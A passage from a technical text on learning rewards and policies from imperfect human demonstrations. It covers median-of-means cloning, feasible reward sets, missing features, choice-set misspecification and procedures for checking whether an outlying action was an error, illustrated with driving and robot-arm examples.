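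On a 5×5 grid, the method gave a weight of zero to an adversarial demonstration and one half to each of two correct ones. In two small control tasks, adversarial demonstrations did no harm while they were in the minority. Once they outnumbered the correct ones, performance fell to that of a random policy. Random demonstrations were easier to detect, even when in the majority, because they are inconsistent with one another.

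This approach suits a data set in which some people didn't know the task or tried to sabotage it, but it handles rare slips poorly. A single catastrophic action in a demonstration of 1,000 steps adds very little entropy, however much reward it loses, so the method would probably keep the whole demonstration, including the error. If it did drop the demonstration, it would also discard the other 999 actions.

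### Learning from the median batch

Medians can limit the effect of outliers without ranking the choices. The ten steering commands from earlier, nine between 8 and 12 degrees and one at 60, have an average of 15. If they are paired as (8, 9), (9, 10), (10, 10), (11, 11) and (12, 60), the averages of the pairs are 8.5, 9.5, 10, 11 and 36, and the median of those averages is 10. The outlier affects only the last pair, and making it larger would not change the median.

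*Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) applies this to behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy the demonstrator's actions without inferring a reward. Ordinary cloning minimises the average of −log π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the policy's probability for the recorded action a in state s. The robust version splits the data at random into batches and uses the median of the batch averages.

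The batches must be small enough that most contain no bad actions. If a fraction ε of n actions is bad and each batch holds at most 1/(3ε) actions, there are at least 3εn batches. At most εn of them can contain a bad action, so at least two thirds contain none. With ε = 0.1, a batch can hold at most three actions. Batches of five would have split the ten steering commands into two groups, and the median of two averages is their midpoint, which is 15 degrees again.

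The full objective compares the policy π with every rival policy π′:

minimise over π the maximum over π′ of median[loss(π) − loss(π′)],

where the median is over the batches. A policy scores well only if no rival beats it clearly on the median batch. In each round, the algorithm divides the data afresh, finds the median batch, and uses its gradient to improve both π and its rival.

#### The guarantee and the tests

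Liu and colleagues allow a fixed share of the state-action pairs, up to half, to be completely arbitrary. They measure the distance between the learned policy and the expert's by the largest difference in the probability that the two assign to any set of actions. The expected square of this distance is at most a constant times

log(|Π|/δ)/n + τ.

Here |Π| is the number of candidate policies, δ sets the confidence level, and τ is the final value of the objective. The first term vanishes as the data grow, but the second doesn't, because it contains a part of order ε plus any error left by the optimisation. The theorem also assumes that the expert's policy is among the candidates.

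For long tasks, the corresponding bound on lost reward is too loose to help. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, a policy can lose at most 100 in total. Ignoring constants, the bound with ε = 0.01 is √0.01 × 100², or 1,000.

The experiments are much more encouraging. Liu and colleagues trained four simulated walking robots on 60,000 state-action pairs each and corrupted up to 20% of the actions, either setting them to the most extreme values allowed or drawing them at random. Ordinary cloning failed badly on the corrupted data. The median method nearly matched the expert at every corruption level, and it did about as well as ordinary cloning on clean data when they reduced the sample to a few thousand pairs.

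It also beat an earlier method that repeatedly refits the policy, weighting each action by its probability under the previous fit. These weights are p^γ with γ = 1, without the correction terms of the density-power loss. Liu and colleagues suggest that the earlier method did worse because each round reinforces outliers that had large weights in the previous one, and because a correct action that the policy hasn't learned yet looks just like an outlier. The first problem applies to trimming too, since it also ranks choices by its own current fit.

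#### When most batches contain no error

The robots' experts were trained agents that behaved consistently, so a clean batch was representative of their behavior. People who err at a low rate are harder to learn from. If the learner fits θ to the two-stakes record with the median objective and sets ε = 0.1, each batch contains three choices. About 82% of the batches then contain no error, so the driver appears perfect in the median batch and θ again grows without limit. For most batches to contain an error, each would need at least 11 choices, which is allowed only if ε is at most 3%.

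#### A policy is not a reward

The median method produces a policy, from which an agent can't work out what to do when conditions change or how to weigh one mistake against another.

Inferring a reward from the cleaned policy would only partly fill this gap. A softmax learner infers the difference in reward between actions from how often errors occur, and the cleaning is meant to remove errors. If the policy always takes the expert's action, softmax implies an infinite difference in reward in every state. A more promising approach would be to put a reward-based choice model inside the median objective, so that the learner fits the reward directly. Liu and colleagues don't test this, and it would still need batches large enough to contain some ordinary errors.

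### Keeping every reward that the behaviour allows

A learner can rule out the rewards under which the demonstrator would have done too badly, instead of estimating a single reward. The remaining rewards form the feasible reward set. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) builds such a set from several imperfect demonstrators. For each demonstrator, the user specifies a bound on how far the demonstrator's average reward falls short of the best possible. The learner keeps every reward function that satisfies all the bounds.

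The shortfall doesn't require a probability model. It depends on the demonstrator's occupancy (the discounted share of time spent on each action in each state) multiplied by the reward for that action. One very bad action therefore counts in proportion to how much reward it loses and its share of the record, much as it does under softmax, but it has no effect until it pushes the total past a limit.

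In the two-stakes record, suppose the quicker route always uses the highway. The driver cares only about time, but the learner also considers reward functions in which using the highway is as bad as h extra minutes. A negative h means the driver likes highways. Under the true reward, h = 0, the 12 ordinary errors add 48 minutes in total, an average of 0.24 minutes per choice. The 40-minute error raises the average to 0.44. The table shows which values of h are feasible.

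| Declared bound per choice | Without the large error | With the large error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 minutes | −1.0 to 4.7 | 2.2 to 4.3 |
| 0.5 minutes | −4.3 to 5.1 | −0.9 to 4.7 |

With a bound of 0.3 minutes, a single error excludes the true reward and leaves only rewards under which the driver dislikes highways. Raising the bound to 0.5 minutes keeps the true reward. In a record ten times as long with the same proportion of ordinary errors, one 40-minute error would add only 0.02 minutes per choice, and the true reward would satisfy the 0.3-minute bound too.

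The guarantees of Kim and colleagues assume that no declared bound excludes the true reward, and that assumption fails here. When it holds, the set shrinks towards the right rewards if either some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a small declared bound, or the demonstrators cover the task so well that every badly wrong reward would make at least one of them exceed its bound. The second result is more surprising because it doesn't require any demonstrator to be good.

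Their main experiment illustrates it with a 20×20 grid containing 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use just one portal. The researchers measured how far the optimal policy falls short under the learned reward, with 0 being perfect. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043 for the feasible-set method. It fell only from 0.564 to 0.550 for a maximum entropy learner, because that learner favours whatever most demonstrators do. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, five demonstrators each knew one arithmetic tool. The feasible-set method preferred the right sequence of tool calls to a nearly right one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the maximum entropy learner.

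These demonstrators made the same mistakes every time because they didn't know any better, so the experiments support using the method when demonstrators have gaps in their knowledge, but don't test it on occasional slips. Kim and colleagues also gave every demonstrator in the grid the same bound, 0.1. In practice nobody knows the right bound, since it depends on the reward the learner is trying to find. They suggest starting with generous bounds and tightening them gradually while checking performance on held-out data.

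The learner must still pick one reward from the set, which always includes a constant reward. Kim and colleagues choose the reward that gives the demonstrators' average behaviour the largest advantage over a policy known to be worse, such as acting at random.

### What each method needs and how it fails

| Method | What the user must supply | Computation | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact density-power loss | γ | about the same as softmax | a small γ lets moderately large errors through |
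| Hölder-DPO | γ | about the same as DPO | loses the size of reward gaps at the default γ and counts close calls as bad labels |
| Trimmed likelihood | the share of bad choices | repeated sorting and refitting | dropping too many choices removes the ordinary errors |
| Median-of-means cloning | an upper limit on the share of bad actions | 2.4 to 4.2 times as long as cloning on clean data | small batches hide the ordinary errors, and there is no reward |
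| Feasible reward set | a bound on each demonstrator's average loss | a linear programme | a tight bound excludes the true reward |

Liu and colleagues timed median-of-means cloning on the four robots, measuring how long each method took to reach 95% of the expert's performance. Median-of-means cloning takes longer because it calculates the loss on all the data to find the median batch. The linear programme for the 20×20 grid is easy to solve because it has only 2,400 variables, one for each state and one for each of the five actions in each state. For larger problems, Kim and colleagues replace the programme with neural networks and a penalty for breaking the bounds.

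An estimate that diverges to infinity shows that the learner has discarded too many errors. But a bound that is slightly too tight may exclude the true reward from the set of plausible rewards without any sign in the output. Refitting with several settings is an easy check for all of these methods. In the two-stakes record, for example, the exact density-power estimate hardly changes once γ reaches about 0.5, whereas the trimmed estimate keeps rising with every choice the learner drops.

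## Deciding whether an outlying action was an error

Robust methods give little weight to an outlying action, one that is very improbable under the fitted model. But an action can also look improbable because the model is wrong. Suppose a driver turns off before a bridge and takes a route that is 40 minutes slower. The driver may have been distracted, or the bridge may have been flooded. If the learner's reward functions have no feature for flooding, the mixture of softmax and random choices attributes the turn to chance with near certainty in either case.

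### Weighing an error against a missing feature

Suppose drivers make such a turn by mistake 1% of the time, and the prior probability that an omitted feature makes the turn correct at a given junction is 0.5%. If drivers visit 1,000 junctions once each, the turn is correct at about five, and they take it there. At the other 995, they take it by mistake about ten times. The odds that an odd-looking turn was an error are therefore about 2 to 1.

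Now suppose drivers visit each junction twice. The five junctions with the omitted feature produce the turn both times. At the other 995, two independent errors have a probability of 0.01², so we would expect only 0.1 such junctions. If the turn occurs twice at the same junction, the odds favour a missing feature by 50 to 1. In general, after n such turns and no ordinary ones,

odds of a missing feature = (0.005 / 0.995) × (1 / 0.01)ⁿ.

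The mixture can't produce this conclusion by itself. None of its reward functions makes the turn the correct action, so it attributes the second turn to chance, just as it did the first. Someone has to count the discounted actions, or add the missing feature as an explicit hypothesis with its own prior probability.

That prior is usually a guess, but its accuracy matters less as evidence accumulates, because each turn divides the odds of error by 100. With a prior of 1 in 10,000 that the action was deliberate, the odds of error are about 100 to 1 after one turn and 1 to 1 after two.

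The calculation also assumes that the feature is always present and that drivers always respond to it, so one ordinary trip across the bridge is strong evidence against the feature. With two odd turns and one ordinary trip, the odds return to about 2 to 1 for error. But if the bridge floods half the time, an ordinary trip is unsurprising, and the same three trips favour flooding by about 6 to 1.

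#### When errors cluster

The weakest assumption is that errors are independent. The table shows the odds after two unusual turns if one error at a junction makes a second error there more likely.

| Probability of a second error after the first | Odds after two odd turns |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 50 to 1 for a missing feature |
| 10% | 5 to 1 for a missing feature |
| 50% | even |
| 100% | 2 to 1 for error |

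Errors often cluster. Mice in decision experiments can stay in an error-prone state for tens to hundreds of trials, and people's choices also show long-lasting changes of strategy. Two odd turns by one tired driver on the same evening are therefore weaker evidence that the turns were not errors than two by different drivers in different weeks.

Errors caused by false beliefs are harder to rule out, because they recur as reliably as actions explained by a missing feature. Repetition shows that the turn has a systematic cause, but someone still has to find out whether that cause makes the turn right.

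### When no reward fits well

A missing feature may affect a whole demonstration instead of one action. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) look for a missing feature by fitting the rationality coefficient β together with the reward weights, fixing the length of the weight vector at 1. If β is low even for the best-fitting weights, the learner may lack a feature that the person cares about.

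In one experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The learner had features only for the arm's speed, its distance from the table and its distance from a laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, the learner inferred a high β for the right weights from ten of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which none of these features measured, the learner inferred a low β for every set of weights.

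Rare errors can also produce a low β. In the laptop task, one good demonstration gave a β of about 100, but all 12 together gave about 1, because two people had brought the cup too close to the laptop. Fitting β to each demonstration separately helps distinguish such errors from a missing feature, which tends to lower β in most demonstrations. If only a few demonstrations were careless, the others still have a high β.

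A missing feature can also go unnoticed. When the researchers changed the starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the learner inferred with high confidence that the laptop mattered. Including other paths that passed close to the laptop lowered β again. Bobu and colleagues warn that a more flexible set of reward functions makes this problem worse, because the learner can explain more of the person's behaviour with the wrong features and treat the rest as slight noise. Only varied demonstrations can then reveal that a feature is missing.

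### When the demonstrator lacked the better option

Even when the reward is right, a person's best available choice can look like a large error if the learner is wrong about what the person could have done. Suppose the quickest route goes through a tunnel that is too low for the driver's van, so the driver takes the quicker of the two remaining routes, which saves four minutes over the other. If the learner thinks the tunnel was available and would have saved 40 minutes, softmax with θ = 1.99 gives the driver's choice a probability of about 1 in 450 million. If the learner considers only the two routes the van could take, the probability is 88%.

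Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, tested such mistakes on four grids, where a simulated person had to reach a goal worth 2 points while avoiding lava. The person always picked the best path from a limited set. The learner used softmax but assumed a different set. Regret is the reward lost compared with a learner that knew the correct set, so negative regret means the mistake helped.

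| Was the best option available to the person? | The learner's mistake about the options | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | leaves some out | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Yes | adds some | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| Yes | leaves some out and adds others | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| No | adds some, including the best | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| No | leaves some out and adds others, including the best | 2.06 | 6.38 |

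In each row the median regret was zero, so most mistakes did no harm. The average in the last row comes largely from a few large losses, the worst of which was 24.7 points. These losses happen when the person's choice is the worst option the learner considers. In one example, the person had two bad paths and took the one with slightly less lava. The learner compared it only with shorter paths that crossed less lava, and inferred that the person liked both long paths and lava.

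Freedman and colleagues also prove that the expected regret is exactly zero if the person makes the same choice from either set and swapping the person's set with the learner's gives an equally likely case. Each case in which the mistake hurts is then balanced by a swapped case in which it helps equally. This result doesn't apply to a learner that always errs in the same direction, because the swapped cases never occur.

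#### Too many options or too few

Freedman and colleagues suggest that learners should err towards assuming too many options. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend the opposite. Their example is a person whose best attempt at carrying coffee with a joystick still spills three quarters of it. A learner that assumes the person could have spilled none will conclude that they wanted to spill it. If the learner considers only options the person really had, it may learn too little, but it won't rule out the true reward. In the extreme case, it considers only the observed action and learns nothing, because that action fits every reward equally well. Their proof assumes that the person always picks the best available option.

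The disagreement is smaller than it looks. The disastrous results in Freedman's last row required two mistakes, adding options the person lacked and leaving out worse ones they had. Assuming more options can correct the second mistake, which lowers the average regret to 0.23, as in the row above. But leaving options out without adding any had an average regret of only 0.04, which fits Jonnavittula and Losey's advice. With 24 cases per row, the difference between 0.04 and 0.23 could be due to chance. A sensible compromise is to include every option the person clearly had, especially the bad ones, and to leave out good ones they may not have been able to use.

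The two papers also report opposite effects on the learner's confidence. In Freedman's simulations, assuming too many options usually made the learner less certain than it should have been. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that this assumption makes the learner overconfident, and they found the same in simulations with imperfect choices. The reason for the difference isn't clear.

Jonnavittula and Losey alter a person's demonstration to find other options the person probably had. They add small disturbances, remove some joystick commands or hold the commands steadier. For example, if these versions all spill more coffee than the original, the person was probably trying not to spill. In a study with ten students and three tasks, this method inferred rewards more accurately than assuming that people could do anything. However, it treats each demonstration as close to the person's best, which suits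 someone struggling with the controls better than an expert who slips once.

### Asking again about neglected features

If the existing data don't show whether an action was an error, the learner can ask for more. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, do this for features that people neglected while demonstrating a task. Someone concentrating on keeping a cup upright may pass a laptop at varying distances, and the learner can't tell whether they don't care about the laptop or weren't paying attention to it.

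Their model gives each feature i its own rationality coefficient:

P(path) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ),

where φᵢ is the total of feature i along the path and θᵢ is its weight in the reward. The data determine only the product βᵢθᵢ. A product near zero could mean indifference (θᵢ = 0) or neglect (βᵢ = 0).

The procedure has four steps:

1. Measure how much each feature varies between demonstrations, and compare this with simulated people who either attend to the feature or ignore it.
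2. Tell the person which features seem neglected, for example by saying that the robot is unsure how to handle the distance to the laptop.
3. Collect a few more demonstrations with those features in mind.
4. Fit one reward to both rounds, but with separate coefficients. The neglected features get a low β in the first round and a high one in the second, and the other features get the reverse.

The last step matters because people who concentrate on the laptop may become less careful about everything else. In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, the new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the rounds had separate coefficients. Pooling the rounds made it worse by 0.017, and asking for more demonstrations without naming a feature made it worse by 0.018.

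Most of this benefit seems to come from the separate coefficients. When Merker and colleagues applied the same coefficients to demonstrations from people who had received no guidance, the remaining advantage of naming the feature wasn't statistically significant. The robot always named the right feature, and the researchers had told participants to care about all four. The study therefore shows that asking can correct known neglect, but doesn't test whether the procedure can distinguish neglect from indifference.

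One large error can make a well-demonstrated feature look neglected. In the earlier steering example, the nine ordinary commands have a variance of 1.5 square degrees, and adding the 60-degree command raises it to 251. The median absolute deviation is 1 degree with or without that command, so a robust measure of spread would avoid this mistake.

#### Comparisons instead of new demonstrations

A follow-up paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, October 2026), replaces the second round of demonstrations with pairwise comparisons. The learner keeps what it inferred about the well-demonstrated features, discards what it inferred about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then asks the person to compare the two paths for which an answer should reduce its uncertainty most. In simulations, the result after five questions was 13%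 better than when the learner started from everything it had inferred from the demonstrations.

If the diagnosis is wrong, the learner throws away good evidence about any feature it mistook for a neglected one, and it performs worse until the answers replace that evidence. Telling people to consider only the neglected feature can also make the results worse. In simulations with one neglected feature, the results improved over the first few questions and then declined, because the answers contained nothing about how to balance that feature against the others.

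In a study with 12 people, correcting the learner's starting beliefs and naming the neglected feature each improved the learned reward. Comparisons were rated much less physically demanding than the earlier demonstrations, averaging 3.8 versus 31.7 out of 100. Overall workload didn't differ significantly (17.4 versus 24.2), and the ratings came from two separate groups.

### A checking procedure

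The easiest check is to refit the reward without the suspect action. If the agent would make the same decisions either way, there is no need to determine whether the action was an error. If several actions look suspicious, they should be removed together as well as one at a time, because a single remaining error can still distort the estimate. This tests how much the actions matter, and removing actions until the fit looks good would discard too many.

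The next step is to list all the actions that the robust method discounted and group them by state, person and time.

| Where the discounted actions occur | Possible explanations | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered | random slips | whether their rate matches the floor measured on choices with known answers |
| One state, several people | missing feature, faulty sensor, shared false belief | what was different about that place |
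| One person, many states | fewer options, other preferences, misunderstood task | what the person could do and was trying to do |
| One session | tiredness, distraction | how the same person acts on other days |

Some clusters of errors appear by chance. Suppose drivers visit 20 junctions 100 times each and err independently 1% of the time, so the average junction has one error. The chance that at least one junction has five or more errors is about 7%, but the chance that at least one has six or more is only about 1%. Six odd turns at one junction would therefore deserve a closer look, even though the other 94 trips there were ordinary.

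The third check is to simulate many data sets from the fitted model and compare their largest errors with the observed ones. Softmax fails this check on the two-stakes record with one 40-minute error, because only about one in 3,000 simulated records contains any error at those stakes. With the mixture, 63% of simulated records contain at least one such error.

That result shows that the mixture allows for enough large errors, but not that this particular action was one. The simulations should therefore record the largest number of discounted actions at any one state and by any one person. Comparing the fitted error floor with a measured one also helps. If people err on 1% of easy questions with known answers but the fitted floor is 5%, about four fifths of the errors it implies need another explanation. None of these checks will reveal a fault that makes the wrong reward fit perfectly, such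 as the screen that hid the tolls from passengers.

The last step is to ask the demonstrator. Offering them the same choice on another day, with the consequences clearly visible, supplies the second occurrence used in the calculation above. If they repeat the choice, the odds shift from 2 to 1 in favor of error to 50 to 1 in favor of a missing feature. If they choose differently, a slip becomes much more likely, unless the circumstances have changed. Asking for a reason can reveal a closed road or a false belief, though people may invent a reason for something they did by accident. For close calls, the learner gains little from asking once, because an honest person may well answer differently the next time.

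If the demonstrator can't answer, an experimenter can change something that would affect the errors under only one of the explanations. Pisupati and colleagues did this to find out whether their rats lapsed through inattention. On some trials with both clicks and flashes, the flashes carried almost no information. A rat would have to pay attention to notice this, so if inattention caused the lapses, the lapse rate should be the same as on ordinary trials with both signals. A model in which rats lapse more when they are less certain fitted the data better than the inattention model.

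### The cost of each wrong call

An agent often has to act before anyone can ask the driver whether an odd turn was an error. Suppose that avoiding the bridge takes an extra 40 minutes, and that driving into a flood is as bad as a delay of 1,000 minutes. After one odd turn, the probability that the model is missing a feature, here a flooded bridge, is about one third. Avoiding the bridge then wastes an average of 27 minutes (two thirds of 40), while the expected harm from crossing is equivalent to 333 minutes. The agent should avoid the bridge even though the turn was probably an error. Crossing would be better only if driving into a flood were equivalent to a delay of less than 80 minutes. If the agent can reach the driver, a two-minute phone call would be better than either choice, provided the answer is reliable.

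The two mistakes also differ in how easily the agent can discover them. An agent that avoids a safe bridge never sees evidence that it is safe, so it may lose 40 minutes on every trip, while an agent that ignores a real warning will find out at the next flood, when the damage is done. A belief based on a single action should therefore expire after a set time or prompt the agent to ask a question.

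Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with someone should stop and ask about low-confidence input, while one that receives only occasional corrections may ignore those it can't explain. In one of their examples, a person pushes a robot arm to keep a mug upright, but the robot's only feature is the distance to the table. With a fixed β, the robot changes the weight it gives that distance and starts to move erratically. When it estimates β, it ignores most of the push and moves smoothly, but it still doesn't learn to keep the mug upright.

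A learner can limit the harm from mistaking a slip for a preference by adding a penalty for that bridge alone, which keeps the error from changing the value it assigns to time elsewhere. Without that penalty, plain softmax makes both mistakes in the bridge example. It lowers the value of time on every road, and it still recommends the bridge because that route is quicker.
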